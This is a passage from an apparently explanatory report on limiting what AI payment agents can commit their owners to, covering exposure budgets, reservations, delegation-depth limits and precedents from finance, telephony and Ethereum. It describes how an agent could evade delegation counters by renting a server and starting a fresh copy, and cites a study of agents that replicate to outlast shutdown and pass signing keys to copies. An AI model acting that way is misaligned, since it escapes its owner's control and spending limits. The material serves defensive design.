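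A total of 265 unsafe permissions passed both the comparison with an expiry date and the wallet policy. Ninety of these were like the coffee permission. In one, the customer had approved 285.09 USDC under a mandate that expired after 46 hours, but a test program took the full amount almost 32 days after signing. The other 175 included payments that could start too early, totals slightly above the cap, and pairs of permissions for one purchase. An agent can create such a pair by retrying a payment and signing a second permission while the first is still valid. Each permission looks correct on its own, but the seller can collect twice.

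The last check in the table is Closure, a program by You and colleagues that works out the possible recipients, total amount and dates from the contract's code. It also accepted all 450 safe permissions, while the wallet policy rejected 108 of them. In a separate test with a real x402 program, Closure blocked the wallet from signing a 26 USDC payment when the customer had approved only 25, although the x402 program's limit was 40.

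The perfect score is less surprising given that the same team wrote the checker and most of the attacks, and could have overlooked the same problem in both. To guard against this, the researchers used a separate tool that built its own attacks. It broke 49 of the 56 unsafe permissions in its sample and none of the permissions that Closure had accepted. The researchers also proved that Closure's approval is reliable if the trusted smart contracts behave as expected.

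The test shows that each of the other checks can miss entire kinds of fault. The percentages in the table don't measure how often agents sign unsafe permissions, because the researchers chose the faults and how many examples of each to include.

The wallet also needs a running total, because closure examines one permission or one pair at a time and leaves out everything else the customer has signed. If the shop's agent signs ten separate permissions for $25 under a $25 mandate, each can pass while together they allow $250. The wallet has to add up all the permissions, including those nobody has used yet.

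A small balance limits the damage when all of this fails. In one part of the test, each customer's wallet held 2,000 USDC. In 90 cases, the wallet had signed an unlimited allowance, which lets a named party keep taking a currency without a maximum. The attackers took the full 2,000 USDC in every one of these cases, and there was nothing more to take. But a permission without an end date also applies to money the owner adds later, so the owner should cancel old permissions before refilling the wallet.

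## How does an exposure budget count what is promised but not yet paid?

The shop's agent could sign fifty one-year contracts and commit the shop to $120,000 without exceeding its spending caps, because the caps count only the first $200 payment on each contract. An exposure budget counts all twelve monthly payments as soon as the agent signs.

### The rule

Let E be the shop's current exposure, w the most that a new action could cost, and B the budget. The software lets the agent act only if:

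E + w ≤ B

Suppose the owner sets B at $10,000. The agent wants the same contracts as before, at $200 a month for twelve months, with the first month due at signing.

| Contract | Exposure before | Worst-case cost | Total | Decision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 | Sign |
| 2 | $2,200 | $2,400 | $4,600 | Sign |
| 3 | $4,400 | $2,400 | $6,800 | Sign |
| 4 | $6,600 | $2,400 | $9,000 | Sign |
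| 5 | $8,800 | $2,400 | $11,200 | Refuse |

The four contracts can cost the shop at most $9,600. It makes no difference whether the agent asks for the fifth a minute or a week later.

The rule keeps exposure at or below B over any number of actions, because exposure starts at zero, each permitted action leaves it at or below B, and paying a bill only lowers it. This holds as long as every commitment goes through the check, w is never too low, and exposure doesn't grow by itself between checks, as it would if a contract renewed automatically.

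Exposure falls as the agent pays, which frees up room in the budget. After three payments on each of the four contracts, exposure is $7,200 and the agent can sign a fifth. The budget therefore limits what the shop has at stake at any one time, but not what it pays in total over time. For example, if the agent buys a $200 advertisement that runs at once and pays for it immediately, no exposure remains and the agent can buy another.

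An owner who wants one limit on both can also count P, everything the agent has already paid:

P + E + w ≤ B

Under this stricter rule, the four contracts permanently use $9,600 of the budget. The agent has $400 left for everything else until the owner raises the budget.

### Reserve first, then act

For each action, the software follows the same steps:

1. It works out the most the action could cost.
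2. It checks whether that amount fits in the budget. If so, it sets the amount aside as a reservation, and if not, it refuses.
3. The agent acts.
4. Once the outcome is known, the software replaces the reservation with the actual cost and releases the rest.

Suppose the agent buys data from a seller that charges by use, up to $300. The software reserves $300, the seller charges $120, and the software releases the remaining $180. If the seller's reply gets lost, the software has to keep the reservation until it finds out what the seller charged.

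Khan, whose catalog of budget overruns appeared earlier, built a version of this for the cost of running AI models. Before each call, the software reserves a high estimate of the price, and afterwards it returns the unused part to the budget. If the call fails, the software keeps the full amount reserved as a precaution, because the provider may still charge for the call.

Khan compared the reservation system with five existing setups on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of two cents. Three limited the number of steps, and two checked the cost only after each call. All five went over the cap in all 30 runs, while the reservation system never did. The runs were nearly identical, so this is closer to one demonstration than to 30 separate results. A four-line counter that used the same estimates did just as well with a single agent, which suggests that the benefit comes from reserving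 before the call and that the code can be simple.

### What to reserve for each kind of commitment

The right reservation depends on the terms of the contract:

| Commitment | Terms | Reservation |
|---|---|---:|
| Subscription | $200 a month for twelve months, no early exit | $2,400 |
| Order with a cancellation fee | $3,000 of stock, 20% fee to cancel | $3,000, or $600 if cancellation is automatic |
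| Loan with a claim only on the collateral | The shop's five-round ether loop | $10,000 |
| Bank loans for the same loop | The shop owes whatever the collateral doesn't cover | $36,893 plus interest |
| Guarantee | A friend's $5,000 loan | $5,000, plus any interest and costs it covers |
| Short sale | No limit on the loss | Refuse |

An open-ended subscription has no fixed total, so the software needs to set an end date. It could reserve six months of payments and cancel in time unless the owner extends the subscription. A yearly contract may renew automatically unless the shop cancels at least 30 days before the renewal date. The shop's exposure rises by $2,400 when that deadline passes, so the software must reserve another $2,400 beforehand or cancel.

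The cancellation fee fairly measures the worst case only while the shop can still cancel and something ensures that it does. If the owner has to notice that the stock isn't selling and write to the supplier, the safe figure is the full $3,000. If the software cancels automatically before the deadline, it can reserve $600 until then, but it has to reserve $3,000 once the deadline passes.

The two loan rows describe the same $36,893 of ether. If the ether became worthless, the shop would lose its own $10,000 in either loop, and in the second it would also owe a bank the $26,893 it had borrowed. A $10,000 budget would therefore allow the first loop but not even one round of the second. Each round of the first loop makes a loss more likely without raising the maximum loss, so one round and five rounds count the same against the exposure budget.

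The budget should reserve the full $5,000 for the guarantee, because the shop will lose either nothing or up to $5,000 and has to be able to pay it. Reserving the average loss would leave far too little. If the friend has a 2% chance of paying nothing back, the average loss is $100, so a $10,000 budget that counted averages would let the agent guarantee a hundred such loans, or $500,000 of debt. The United States government budgets for its loan guarantees by their estimated long-term cost, under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990. This makes sense for a government, which has thousands of guarantees and the power to tax, but not for a shop with one guarantee.

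In a short sale, an investor borrows a share, sells it, and has to buy one back later. If the investor sells at $100 and the price rises to $500, the loss is $400, and it can keep growing because the price has no upper limit. The software can't reserve an unlimited amount, so it should refuse the trade unless the agent also limits the loss. An option to buy the share at $150 would limit it to $50 plus the price of the option. An instruction to buy automatically at $150 doesn't guarantee a limit, since the price can jump from $140 to $200 overnight.

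The shop takes a similar risk if its agent sells goods that the shop hasn't bought yet. Suppose a customer pays $1,000 for 100 mugs, and then the supplier's price triples. If the terms of sale let the shop refund the payment and owe nothing more, the software can reserve $1,000, but otherwise the most the shop could have to pay is unclear.

### A law against promising too much

The United States Congress had the same trouble with federal departments in the nineteenth century. Some signed contracts for more money than Congress had granted them, or spent a year's funds in a few months. Suppliers had already done the work, so Congress felt obliged to pay.

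The Antideficiency Act, which grew out of this, limits promises as well as payments. Unless another law allows it, federal employees may not spend or commit more than Congress has made available, or sign a contract before Congress has provided the money. When an agency signs a $100,000 contract for office repairs, it normally records the whole $100,000 at once, even if it will pay in stages. The agency can't use that money for anything else in the meantime.

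For some multiyear contracts, agencies may set aside the first year's cost plus the estimated cost of ending the contract early, which is like reserving the cancellation fee. Agencies generally can't promise to cover another party's losses without limit, because no fixed sum would be certain to cover them.

The Act is a good precedent for counting promises when someone makes them, but it relies on people to follow it. Agencies still break it, sometimes by mistake, and then have to report the violation to the president and Congress. Software that enforces an exposure budget can block a contract before the agent signs it.

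### Checking orders before they leave

Stockbrokers need a faster check, because their computers can send thousands of orders a second. Some also let customers send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name, which leaves the broker responsible for the trades.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must prevent orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits "in the aggregate" for each customer and for the broker itself. The controls must also catch orders that look like mistakes or duplicates.

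The rule covers offers too. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that any firm offer to buy or sell counts as an order. The shop should treat offers the same way. If its agent offers five suppliers $2,000 each for the same batch of mugs, and each can accept until Friday, the shop could owe $10,000. The software should reserve the full $10,000, then release $8,000 once one supplier has accepted and the agent has withdrawn the other four offers.

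The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to keep direct and exclusive control of customers' limits, because a customer in charge of the limits "would be policing itself". Brokers may buy the software from another company only if that company is independent of the customer. The shop's agent is in the customer's position, so it should be able to request a reservation but not change the budget or edit the record.

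The rule doesn't specify how high the limits should be. SEC staff expect each broker to be able to explain how its chosen figure meaningfully limits exposure. This is reasonable because customers differ so much, but it can allow limits that are far too high. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, still lists unreasonable capital thresholds and credit limits among firms' failings.

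### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker without such a check, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, about a year after the rule took effect.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still had old code for splitting a customer's order into many small ones. The code had once counted completed trades so it could stop when the order was full, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders for customers who had already received their shares. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

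Knight did have limits and warnings, but none of them could stop the orders:

- Some trading groups had position limits, but these left out orders that Knight had sent and not yet completed.
- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to the system that sent orders.
- The main monitoring screen showed trades only afterwards. It didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
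- Another system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and this made those servers send unwanted orders too.

Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, or roughly $2.5 million for every second of trading. At that average pace, a $2 million limit that blocked new orders would have taken effect within about a second and kept the loss tiny compared with the actual loss. It wouldn't have repaired the code, and the SEC points out that a second technician could have caught the original mistake.

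Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was its first under the market access rule.

### When may two positions cancel out?

About $3.5 billion of Knight's $6.65 billion was in shares it had bought, and $3.15 billion was in shares it had sold short. Netting the two, or subtracting one from the other, leaves only $350 million. Knight lost more than that because it had bought shares in 80 companies and sold short shares in 74 others, so a gain on one group didn't have to make up for a loss on the other.

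If Knight had bought and sold short the same number of shares in the same company, netting would have been reasonable. Any rise in the price would have earned Knight as much on the shares it bought as it lost on the shares it sold short.

An owner should net a gain against a loss only if the gain is certain to arrive whenever the loss does. Suppose the shop's agent orders mugs for $2,000, and a customer has already agreed to buy them for $2,500. The shop still has $2,000 of exposure, because the customer could go bankrupt and the shop would still owe the supplier. If the supplier owes the shop a $300 refund, and the shop may deduct it from the bill even if the supplier goes bankrupt, the software can count the exposure as $1,700.

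When in doubt, the software can add up the worst cases of the separate commitments. Their combined worst case can't be higher than that sum, so any error would only make the budget too strict.

### Counting harm other than money

An agent can also harm its owner in ways that a dollar budget misses, for instance by deleting a database or emailing customers' details to a stranger. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a system that keeps six limits for each session:

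- how many times agents may delegate
- the total "blast radius", a score for potential damage
- the number of irreversible actions
- how sensitive the data may be
- how far the agent may combine actions across different areas
- the cost of computing.

Software outside the model enforces these limits. The last one covers the cost of running the agent, so it doesn't limit purchases.

To calculate the blast radius, the organization gives each resource a score between 0 and 1. By default, 40% of the score depends on how many people or systems the damage could affect, 40% on how hard it would be to undo, and 20% on how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and an email to an outsider 0.78. The software adds up the scores of what the agent has used and blocks anything that would push the total over the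 limit.

Suppose an agent has a limit of 1.0 and has used 0.14 of it by changing one calendar entry. It has 0.86 left, enough to send an email. It then delegates to a sub-agent, whose limit by default is 70% of the agent's, or 0.70. The sub-agent also inherits the 0.14 already used, so it has 0.56 left. It can edit the shared document, but it can't send the email or open the customer record.

Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it, because the sub-agent's permissions are always a subset of its parent's, its limit is no higher, and it starts with at least as much already used. The same argument applies at each step down the chain. But the proof follows one chain at a time, so by itself it doesn't limit what ten sub-agents of the same parent could do together.

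Muruaga tested the protection with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of an ordinary task and an attempted attack. The full system reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve the blocked actions that needed approval. Completion of banking tasks fell more than average, from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them.

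In a separate test, Muruaga inserted fraudulent money transfers into banking tasks. The transfers succeeded 75% of the time without the system and never with it, mainly because of a rule against combining certain actions rather than the six limits. The lost tasks likewise reflect all of the system's checks together, so the study doesn't show how many would be lost with a blast-radius limit alone.

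For the shop, the scores could supplement a dollar budget but not replace it. The system doesn't examine the details of a permitted action, so it would treat a $50 transfer and a $5,000 transfer alike. It also starts a new count in each session, while a record of twelve-month contracts has to last at least twelve months. One of Muruaga's test attacks succeeded by splitting its steps between two sessions.

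### A ledger for reservations

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does count money. They are executives at ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software, and they present a design but no measurements of how well it works.

In their example, a company lets its purchasing agent pay approved suppliers of cloud services up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. When the agent proposes to pay a $3,800 invoice, a ledger reserves that amount from the monthly limit, and the system then issues a single-use permission for that exact payment. Before the money moves, ten conditions must hold, including a valid reservation and payment details that match the approved ones. The reservation lasts until it expires, someone cancels or releases it, or the payment goes through. The ledger handles requests one at a time, so two payments can't use the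 same part of the limit.

If the agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, two people have to approve it. The system reserves the money before asking them, so it is still available when they answer. Their approval covers only this payment and doesn't raise the agent's own limits. This is sensible, because an owner who approves one large order probably doesn't mean to approve the next.

These examples all concern single payments. If the shop's agent signed a twelve-month contract and the ledger reserved only the first $200, the other $2,200 would not count against the budget, and the agent could again commit the shop to more than the budget allows. The ledger would have to reserve the full $2,400 and keep the unpaid part reserved until the contract ended. It can let a reservation expire for a proposal that nobody has accepted, but not for a signed contract.

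### Are worst cases too hard to estimate?

Some costs have no obvious maximum. Khan notes that providers of reasoning models charge for hidden reasoning, which the customer's limit on answer length may not cover. Early estimates for these models have been wrong by a factor of ten. A provider can also change its prices during a session, or add text to a request after the customer has sent it. In each case, the reservation may be too small, and if it is, the budget no longer guarantees a limit on spending.

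This is a serious problem for services that charge by use, but less so for most of what a shop buys, because a subscription or a pallet of mugs has a price in the contract. For other purchases, the estimate only needs to be at least as high as the final charge, so the agent can ask the seller to agree to a maximum. If the seller won't, the software can pass the decision to the owner.

### What if everything goes wrong at once?

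A good objection to budgets based on likely losses is that, in a crisis, assets that normally move separately can fall together, and forced sales can push them down further. Suppose an owner sets aside $2,600 for losses on ether and assumes that its price won't fall by more than 20%. The agent can then hold $13,000 of ether, and a 50% fall would cost $6,500. A calm history is weak evidence that an asset is safe, as Aave's lenders found with rsETH.

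The objection is much weaker against a budget that adds up true worst cases. If the shop has guaranteed a $5,000 loan, owes $2,400 on a contract and holds $2,600 of ether, the software counts $10,000, which is the most the shop can lose even if all three go wrong on the same day.

A market crash can leave the shop unable to pay its bills even when its promises are within the budget. If it keeps the money for those bills in ether and the price of ether halves, it will have only half the money it needs. The owner should keep that money in the currency of the bills.

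Selling in a hurry also brings in less than the current price. Knight's trades made up over half the trading in 37 stocks, whose prices moved by more than 10%. If the shop holds a large position in a small market, the software should value that position at much less than the quoted price, or at zero.

### How much money do reservations tie up?

High estimates make the budget safer but use it up faster. Khan reports that the default estimates reserved four to six times the actual cost of a call. Over 5,190 calls, the ratio averaged 6.2, but its median was 2.5 because a few calls had very large reservations. A version that adjusts its estimates as it runs had a median ratio of 2.1.

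The reservations of 6.2 times the cost before the estimates were adjusted and 2.1 times after are not directly comparable, because the first figure is an average and the second a median. In Khan's direct comparison, the share of reserved money that the calls actually used rose from 25.5% to 47.5%, which means reservations fell from about 3.9 times the cost to 2.1. Counting the text exactly before each call brings reservations close to the actual cost, but adds roughly one to two seconds to every call.

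Khan also ran a live test with 40 tasks and a budget of five cents. The software allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, although the agent had spent only about four cents. At the average cost per task, the remaining money would have paid for about five more. Without a limit, all 40 tasks would have cost an estimated 7.3 cents, so most of the refusals were necessary.

A reservation ties up real money if the owner uses a prepaid account, because the account has to hold the reserved amount. In Khan's example, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of 50 cents would need $3,000 a day for reservations, though it spends only $500. If the company pays by invoice, the reservation is only a ledger entry, and the company can use its cash for other things.

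How long a reservation lasts matters to the shop as much as the size of the estimate. A model call takes seconds, and then the unused part of its reservation is available again. A guarantee on a three-year loan can take up half of a $10,000 budget for three years and never cost anything, so the owner may well decide that the agent shouldn't give guarantees at all.

If high estimates make the budget too tight, it is safer to keep a separate budget for costs that are hard to predict than to raise the limit on everything. The $10,000 limit on contracts can then stay as it is. If the software reserves four times the real cost of the hard-to-predict items, a single $40,000 budget would let the agent spend about $10,000 on them. But it would also let the agent sign sixteen of the $2,400 contracts, whose estimates are exact, and commit the shop to $38,400.

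## Do limits on recursion and delegation depth bound the total?

An exposure budget works only if the software can estimate the most each action could cost. A recursion limit needs no such estimate because the software counts actions instead of dollars. The shop's owner might let sub-agents create further sub-agents, but only five levels deep. Whether this limits what the shop could lose depends on what the software counts.

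### Steps, levels, sub-agents and reuses

Four counts are easy to confuse:

- the steps one agent takes during a run
- the levels of delegation between the first agent and the last
- the sub-agents that each agent may create
- the times a borrower may use one asset as collateral.

LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, stops an agent with an error if it reaches the "recursion limit", a maximum number of steps, before finishing. The limit is meant to prevent infinite loops, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. Complex agents can also reach the default limit during normal work, according to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, and the developer can then raise it to 1,000 by changing one number. If an agent can pay $200 at every step, a limit of 1,000 steps allows it to spend $200,000.

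According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, sub-agents can delegate down to level five by default, and each agent can have five active sub-agents at a time. The owner can lower the depth limit to one level or raise the sub-agent limit to twenty. Earlier versions allowed only one level by default.

OpenClaw also limits how many sub-agents run at once, to eight by default. One version of its documentation describes this limit as global. Another describes separate slots for each agent that starts sub-agents, in which case a large tree could have far more than eight running. An owner who relies on this limit should test it first.

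In Claude Code, developers can set a maximum number of turns for each sub-agent or block delegation entirely. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* adds that sub-agents' requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so creating more sub-agents doesn't raise those limits. But the limits cover only use of the model, not what the agents buy.

### How branching multiplies the total

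Let b be the number of sub-agents each agent creates, and d the number of levels below the first agent. The first level has b agents, the second has b², and so on. If b is more than one, the total number of agents is:

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

If each agent creates three sub-agents, down to five levels below the first agent, there are (3^6 − 1) / 2 = 364 agents. If each makes one $200 payment, the shop pays $72,800, although no agent has exceeded the $200 cap or the depth limit.

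| Sub-agents per agent | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Five levels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 364 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 111,111 |

OpenClaw's default limits of five sub-agents per agent and five levels of delegation allow a tree of 3,906 agents, which could spend $781,200 at $200 each. With twenty sub-agents per agent and the same depth, the tree could grow to about 3.4 million agents.

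In the tree of 364 agents, 243 are on the fifth and lowest level, so allowing only four levels would cut the total to 121 agents and $24,200. A lower depth limit therefore helps a lot, but only if the number of sub-agents per agent is also limited. Bubble, a tool for building apps without writing code, has a default depth limit of 10. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* gives an example in which one workflow starts 1,000 others. All of them run, because each is only one level below the first.

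OpenClaw's limit of five sub-agents counts only active ones, so when a sub-agent finishes, its parent can start another. Even if only eight run at once and each takes fifteen minutes, 768 can run in a day, or $153,600 at $200 each. To limit the total, the software would have to count every sub-agent ever created.

### Phone calls that multiplied

Internet telephony had the same problem with depth limits. Many internet phone systems set up calls with the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), in which servers pass a request along until it reaches the right phone. A server may also fork the request, which means sending it to several destinations, such as a desk phone and a mobile. Each request carries a counter that normally starts at 70 and falls by one whenever a server forwards the request, and servers stop forwarding it when the counter reaches zero.

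*Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008), the standard also known as RFC 5393, describes how an attacker could multiply requests despite a limit on how many times each one can be forwarded. The attacker opens two accounts on each of two servers and sets every account to forward its calls to both accounts on the other server. One request becomes two, then four, then eight. By the time the forwarding counters reach zero, there have been 2^71 − 1 requests, about 2.4 billion trillion.

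Engineers tried a version of this at a testing event, with the counter starting at no more than 20. After a handful of messages, the servers began to flood each other, and some that restarted immediately resumed sending requests. The engineers stopped after several hours and estimated that the test would have taken almost ten days to finish. With a counter starting at 70, it would have taken three trillion years.

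The standard's first remedy requires a server to check, before it forks a request, whether the same request has already passed through it. This reduces the total to 14 requests in the example with four accounts. But an attacker with more accounts can have each one forward to all the others, so that a request is forwarded many times before it repeats. Ten accounts can still produce 9,864,100 requests.

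The second remedy is a breadth allowance, normally 60. A server that forwards a request to two destinations might give each branch 30, which that branch must divide among any further branches. The depth counter had failed because every branch received a full copy of it. Branches share the breadth allowance, so no more than 60 can be active at once, however often the request forks.

When a branch finishes, however, the server gets its share back and can use it for another branch. The allowance therefore spreads an attack over more time without reducing the total number of requests. Sparks and colleagues considered never returning the allowance, which would have capped the total, but rejected this because people expected it to break existing phone systems. They also decided against a much lower depth limit, since ordinary requests might no longer reach their destination.

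Those were good reasons for a phone network, where spreading out a flood gives operators time to stop it. They are weaker for a shop, because a thousand unwanted orders cost the same whether they are placed over a minute or a month. The shop's owner can choose the stricter version and give the agent an allowance of, say, ten sub-agents that never refills.

### Why Ethereum hardly needs its depth limit

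The sender of an Ethereum transaction sets the maximum gas, Ethereum's unit of computation, that it can use. Every operation uses up part of that maximum. When one smart contract calls another, it passes on some of its remaining gas and gets back whatever the other doesn't use. All the calls together therefore can't use more gas than the sender allowed, no matter how they branch.

Ethereum also limited nested calls to a depth of 1,024, which attackers could exploit to sabotage other people's contracts. An attacker could nest calls almost to the limit before calling the victim's contract, so that contract's next call would fail.

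Buterin's (2016) Ethereum proposal EIP-150, *Gas cost changes for IO-heavy operations*, dealt with this by letting a contract pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas. Each level of calls then has less gas than the one above, and Buterin estimated that the practical maximum is about 340 levels. The old limit of 1,024 levels still exists, as RareSkills' *EIP-150 and the 63/64 Rule for Gas* notes, but transactions are unlikely to reach it.

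The practical maximum depends on the amount of gas, G. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-7686* estimates it as:

maximum depth ≈ 1 + log((G + 6,300) / 6,400) / log(64 / 63)

With 30 million gas, that is about 537 levels, and doubling the gas adds only about 44 more. But a large enough increase can bring the problem back. MegaETH, a blockchain compatible with Ethereum, supports up to 10 billion gas per block, and the formula then gives about 900 levels. According to MegaETH's *Gas Forwarding*, its contracts may therefore pass on only 98/100 of their remaining gas, which lowers the limit to about 700 levels.

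Bitslog's *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2021) criticizes the 63/64 rule but agrees with Buterin that a single limit on gas is better than separate limits on gas and depth. Likewise, if all 364 of the shop's agents draw on one $10,000 budget, they can commit at most $10,000 in total, however many levels they form.

A budget like this still depends on correct prices. EIP-150 was mainly a response to attackers who had found operations that cost too little gas for the work they caused. When the change was announced in October 2016, the network had been under sustained attack for weeks (Swende, 2016, *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*). The proposal raised the price of looking up an account's balance from 20 gas to 400, of calling another contract from 40 to 700, and of deleting a contract from zero to 5,000. The shop's budget would have a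 similar flaw if it counted a year-long contract as free because the first month was free.

### Where counting reuses works

Limiting the number of steps works better for repeated borrowing than for delegation. Each new loan is smaller than the last because the agent can borrow only part of the value of what it has just bought, whereas each level of sub-agents is larger than the one before.

*Counted NFT Transfers* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit of this kind for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are unique digital items such as artworks or tickets. Each token counts its transfers and blocks any beyond a maximum. Using a token as collateral takes at least two transfers, one to the lender and one back, so a token limited to ten transfers can be used as collateral at most five times.

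The formula for reused bonds also gives the borrower's total assets, with the loan-to-value ratio as the share passed on. The table applies it to a $10,000 stake and a 70% ratio. The last column shows what the borrower has left if the price falls by 30%, ignoring interest and the cost of forced sales.

| Loops | Multiple of the stake | Assets | Debt | Left after a 30% fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
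| None | 1.00 | $10,000 | $0 | $7,000 |
| 1 | 1.70 | $17,000 | $7,000 | $4,900 |
| 2 | 2.19 | $21,900 | $11,900 | $3,430 |
| 3 | 2.53 | $25,330 | $15,330 | $2,401 |
| 5 | 2.94 | $29,412 | $19,412 | $1,176 |
| No limit | 3.33 | $33,333 | $23,333 | $0 |

The first two loops account for 51% of the debt the borrower could build up with unlimited loops, and the first five for 83%, so a limit on loops has to be very low to make much difference. A limit of five loops reduces the maximum multiple by only 12%, and a limit of two reduces it by 34%.

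Wang and colleagues also simulated a 30% price fall. With a limit of ten transfers, the chain of losses was shorter and the total loss smaller than with a limit of fifty, which is almost the same as no limit. The lower limit had to reduce losses, because borrowers with less debt lose less. The simulation is weak evidence of how much a limit would help in a real market, because the tokens and their trading histories were synthetic.

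A lower loan-to-value ratio can bound the total more tightly than a limit on loops. At 50%, a borrower who loops forever reaches only twice the stake, which is less than two loops allow at 70%. Limiting loops is most useful when the ratio is high. At the 93% that Aave allowed for rsETH, endless looping would give 14.3 times the stake, but five loops would give only about 5 times.

Counting how many times each token is deposited wouldn't stop the shop's ether loop, because the agent deposits newly bought ether every time. The software would have to count the agent's loans instead.

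Even when the same token circulates, its owner can avoid the counter by putting the token into a contract and selling control of the contract. The token moves only once, however often the contract changes hands. Moving a token to another blockchain may also reset the count. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their limit as a budgeting tool, not a guarantee. They argue that the workaround rarely pays, because setting up the contract costs about $40 and its fees become cheaper than ordinary transfers only after about 221 transfers. That argument is reasonable for someone trying to save on fees, but a borrower who wants another $5,000 loan would readily pay $40 to get around the limit.

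### When an agent pays for a new agent

An agent can get around a delegation counter in a similar way. OpenClaw records each sub-agent's level with its session. But if the shop's agent rents a server for $10 and installs a fresh copy of OpenClaw there, the copy starts as a main agent at level zero and can create five levels of sub-agents. The shop's books would show an ordinary server bill, and the $1,000 daily cap would allow 100 such rentals a day.

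If a call leaves the internet for the ordinary telephone network and comes back, the request may lose its history on the way. Sparks and colleagues warn in the phone standard that the depth counter, the loop check and the breadth allowance all fail if that history is lost.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine agents that would copy themselves like this to stay in operation. Such an agent earns money online, pays for AI models and servers in cryptocurrency, and starts new copies when it can afford them. The group survives as long as it adds copies faster than people shut them down. The copies could arrange their money in three ways:

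- With a shared wallet, all copies pay from one balance. That balance limits their total payments, and the owner can stop them by withdrawing the money.
- With independent wallets, each copy keeps what it earns, and the owner has no control over it.
- With two wallets each, the copies keep enough to operate and send part of any surplus to a wallet they share with the owner.

Giving a copy of an agent its own wallet doesn't necessarily add to what the owner could lose. If the shop's agent gives a copy $200 and the copy can't act in the shop's name, the shop loses at most $200. The shop could lose more if the copy also receives its card or signing key, because the copy can then make commitments for the shop that no counter links to the first agent. Qu and colleagues include keys among the things an agent would transfer to a new copy.

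It is unclear how close agents are to supporting themselves. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a 2025 test in which Manus, a leading agent at the time, completed only 2.5% of freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is a poor guide to their current abilities. But the shop's agent wouldn't need to earn anything, because it could pay for its first copies with the owner's $10,000.

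Most agents that hire other agents will do so through ordinary purchases, such as paying a research service that runs its own agents. If the service charges a fixed $5 for a report, the owner doesn't need to know whether it used one agent or a thousand, because the service bears that cost. The number of agents matters if the service charges by use or can sign contracts on the owner's behalf. The owner should then require a maximum price and forbid the service to pass on its permission to sign.

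### What depth limits are good for

A depth limit is much simpler to run than an exposure budget. Each request carries one number, which software can check without knowing any prices or consulting a shared ledger. In OpenClaw, sub-agents at the deepest level don't receive the tools for creating more sub-agents, so they can't create any even if the model makes a mistake. Auditors can check afterwards that the limit was kept by reading one number in each record.

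A depth limit can also stop a runaway loop earlier than a budget would. Suppose two kinds of sub-agent keep handing the same task to each other, and each new sub-agent orders $200 of packaging before passing the task on. With a limit of five levels, the shop pays for at most six orders, or $1,200, including one from the first agent. A $10,000 budget would allow fifty orders. The depth limit also works if the budget's price estimates are wrong.

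Fewer levels also make the agents easier to supervise. In OpenClaw, each agent sees only the reports of its own sub-agents, so news of a bad order at level five has to pass through four other sub-agents and the main agent before it reaches the owner. Any of them could leave it out.

A low limit can interrupt legitimate work, and developers may respond by raising it until it no longer restricts anything. That is a serious concern for a large software project, but less so for a shop, where a sub-agent that orders mugs rarely needs sub-agents of its own. The shop's owner could allow one level of delegation and ten sub-agents in total. If the main agent and its sub-agents may each make only one $200 payment, the shop pays at most $2,200. But if that payment can be the first month of a one-year contract, they can commit the shop to $26,400.

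## How can many agents share one budget without overspending it?

The shop's owner could let all ten sub-agents draw on one $10,000 budget instead of giving each its own limit. That limits their total spending only if no two of them can use the same dollar.

### A permission can be copied

A permission to spend up to $50 doesn't shrink when someone uses it, so ten sub-agents with copies of it can spend $500. If they draw on a shared balance of $50 instead, then once one sub-agent has taken $30, the others have only $20 left.

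*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses permissions of this kind. Agents pass each other a digital credential, and each agent that delegates adds a signed block that can narrow the permissions but never widen them. In one example, a person gives a coordinating agent a limit of 500 cents, and that agent gives a research agent a limit of 100 cents. Whoever receives the credential can check the signatures and confirm that 100 is no more than 500, without contacting a central server.

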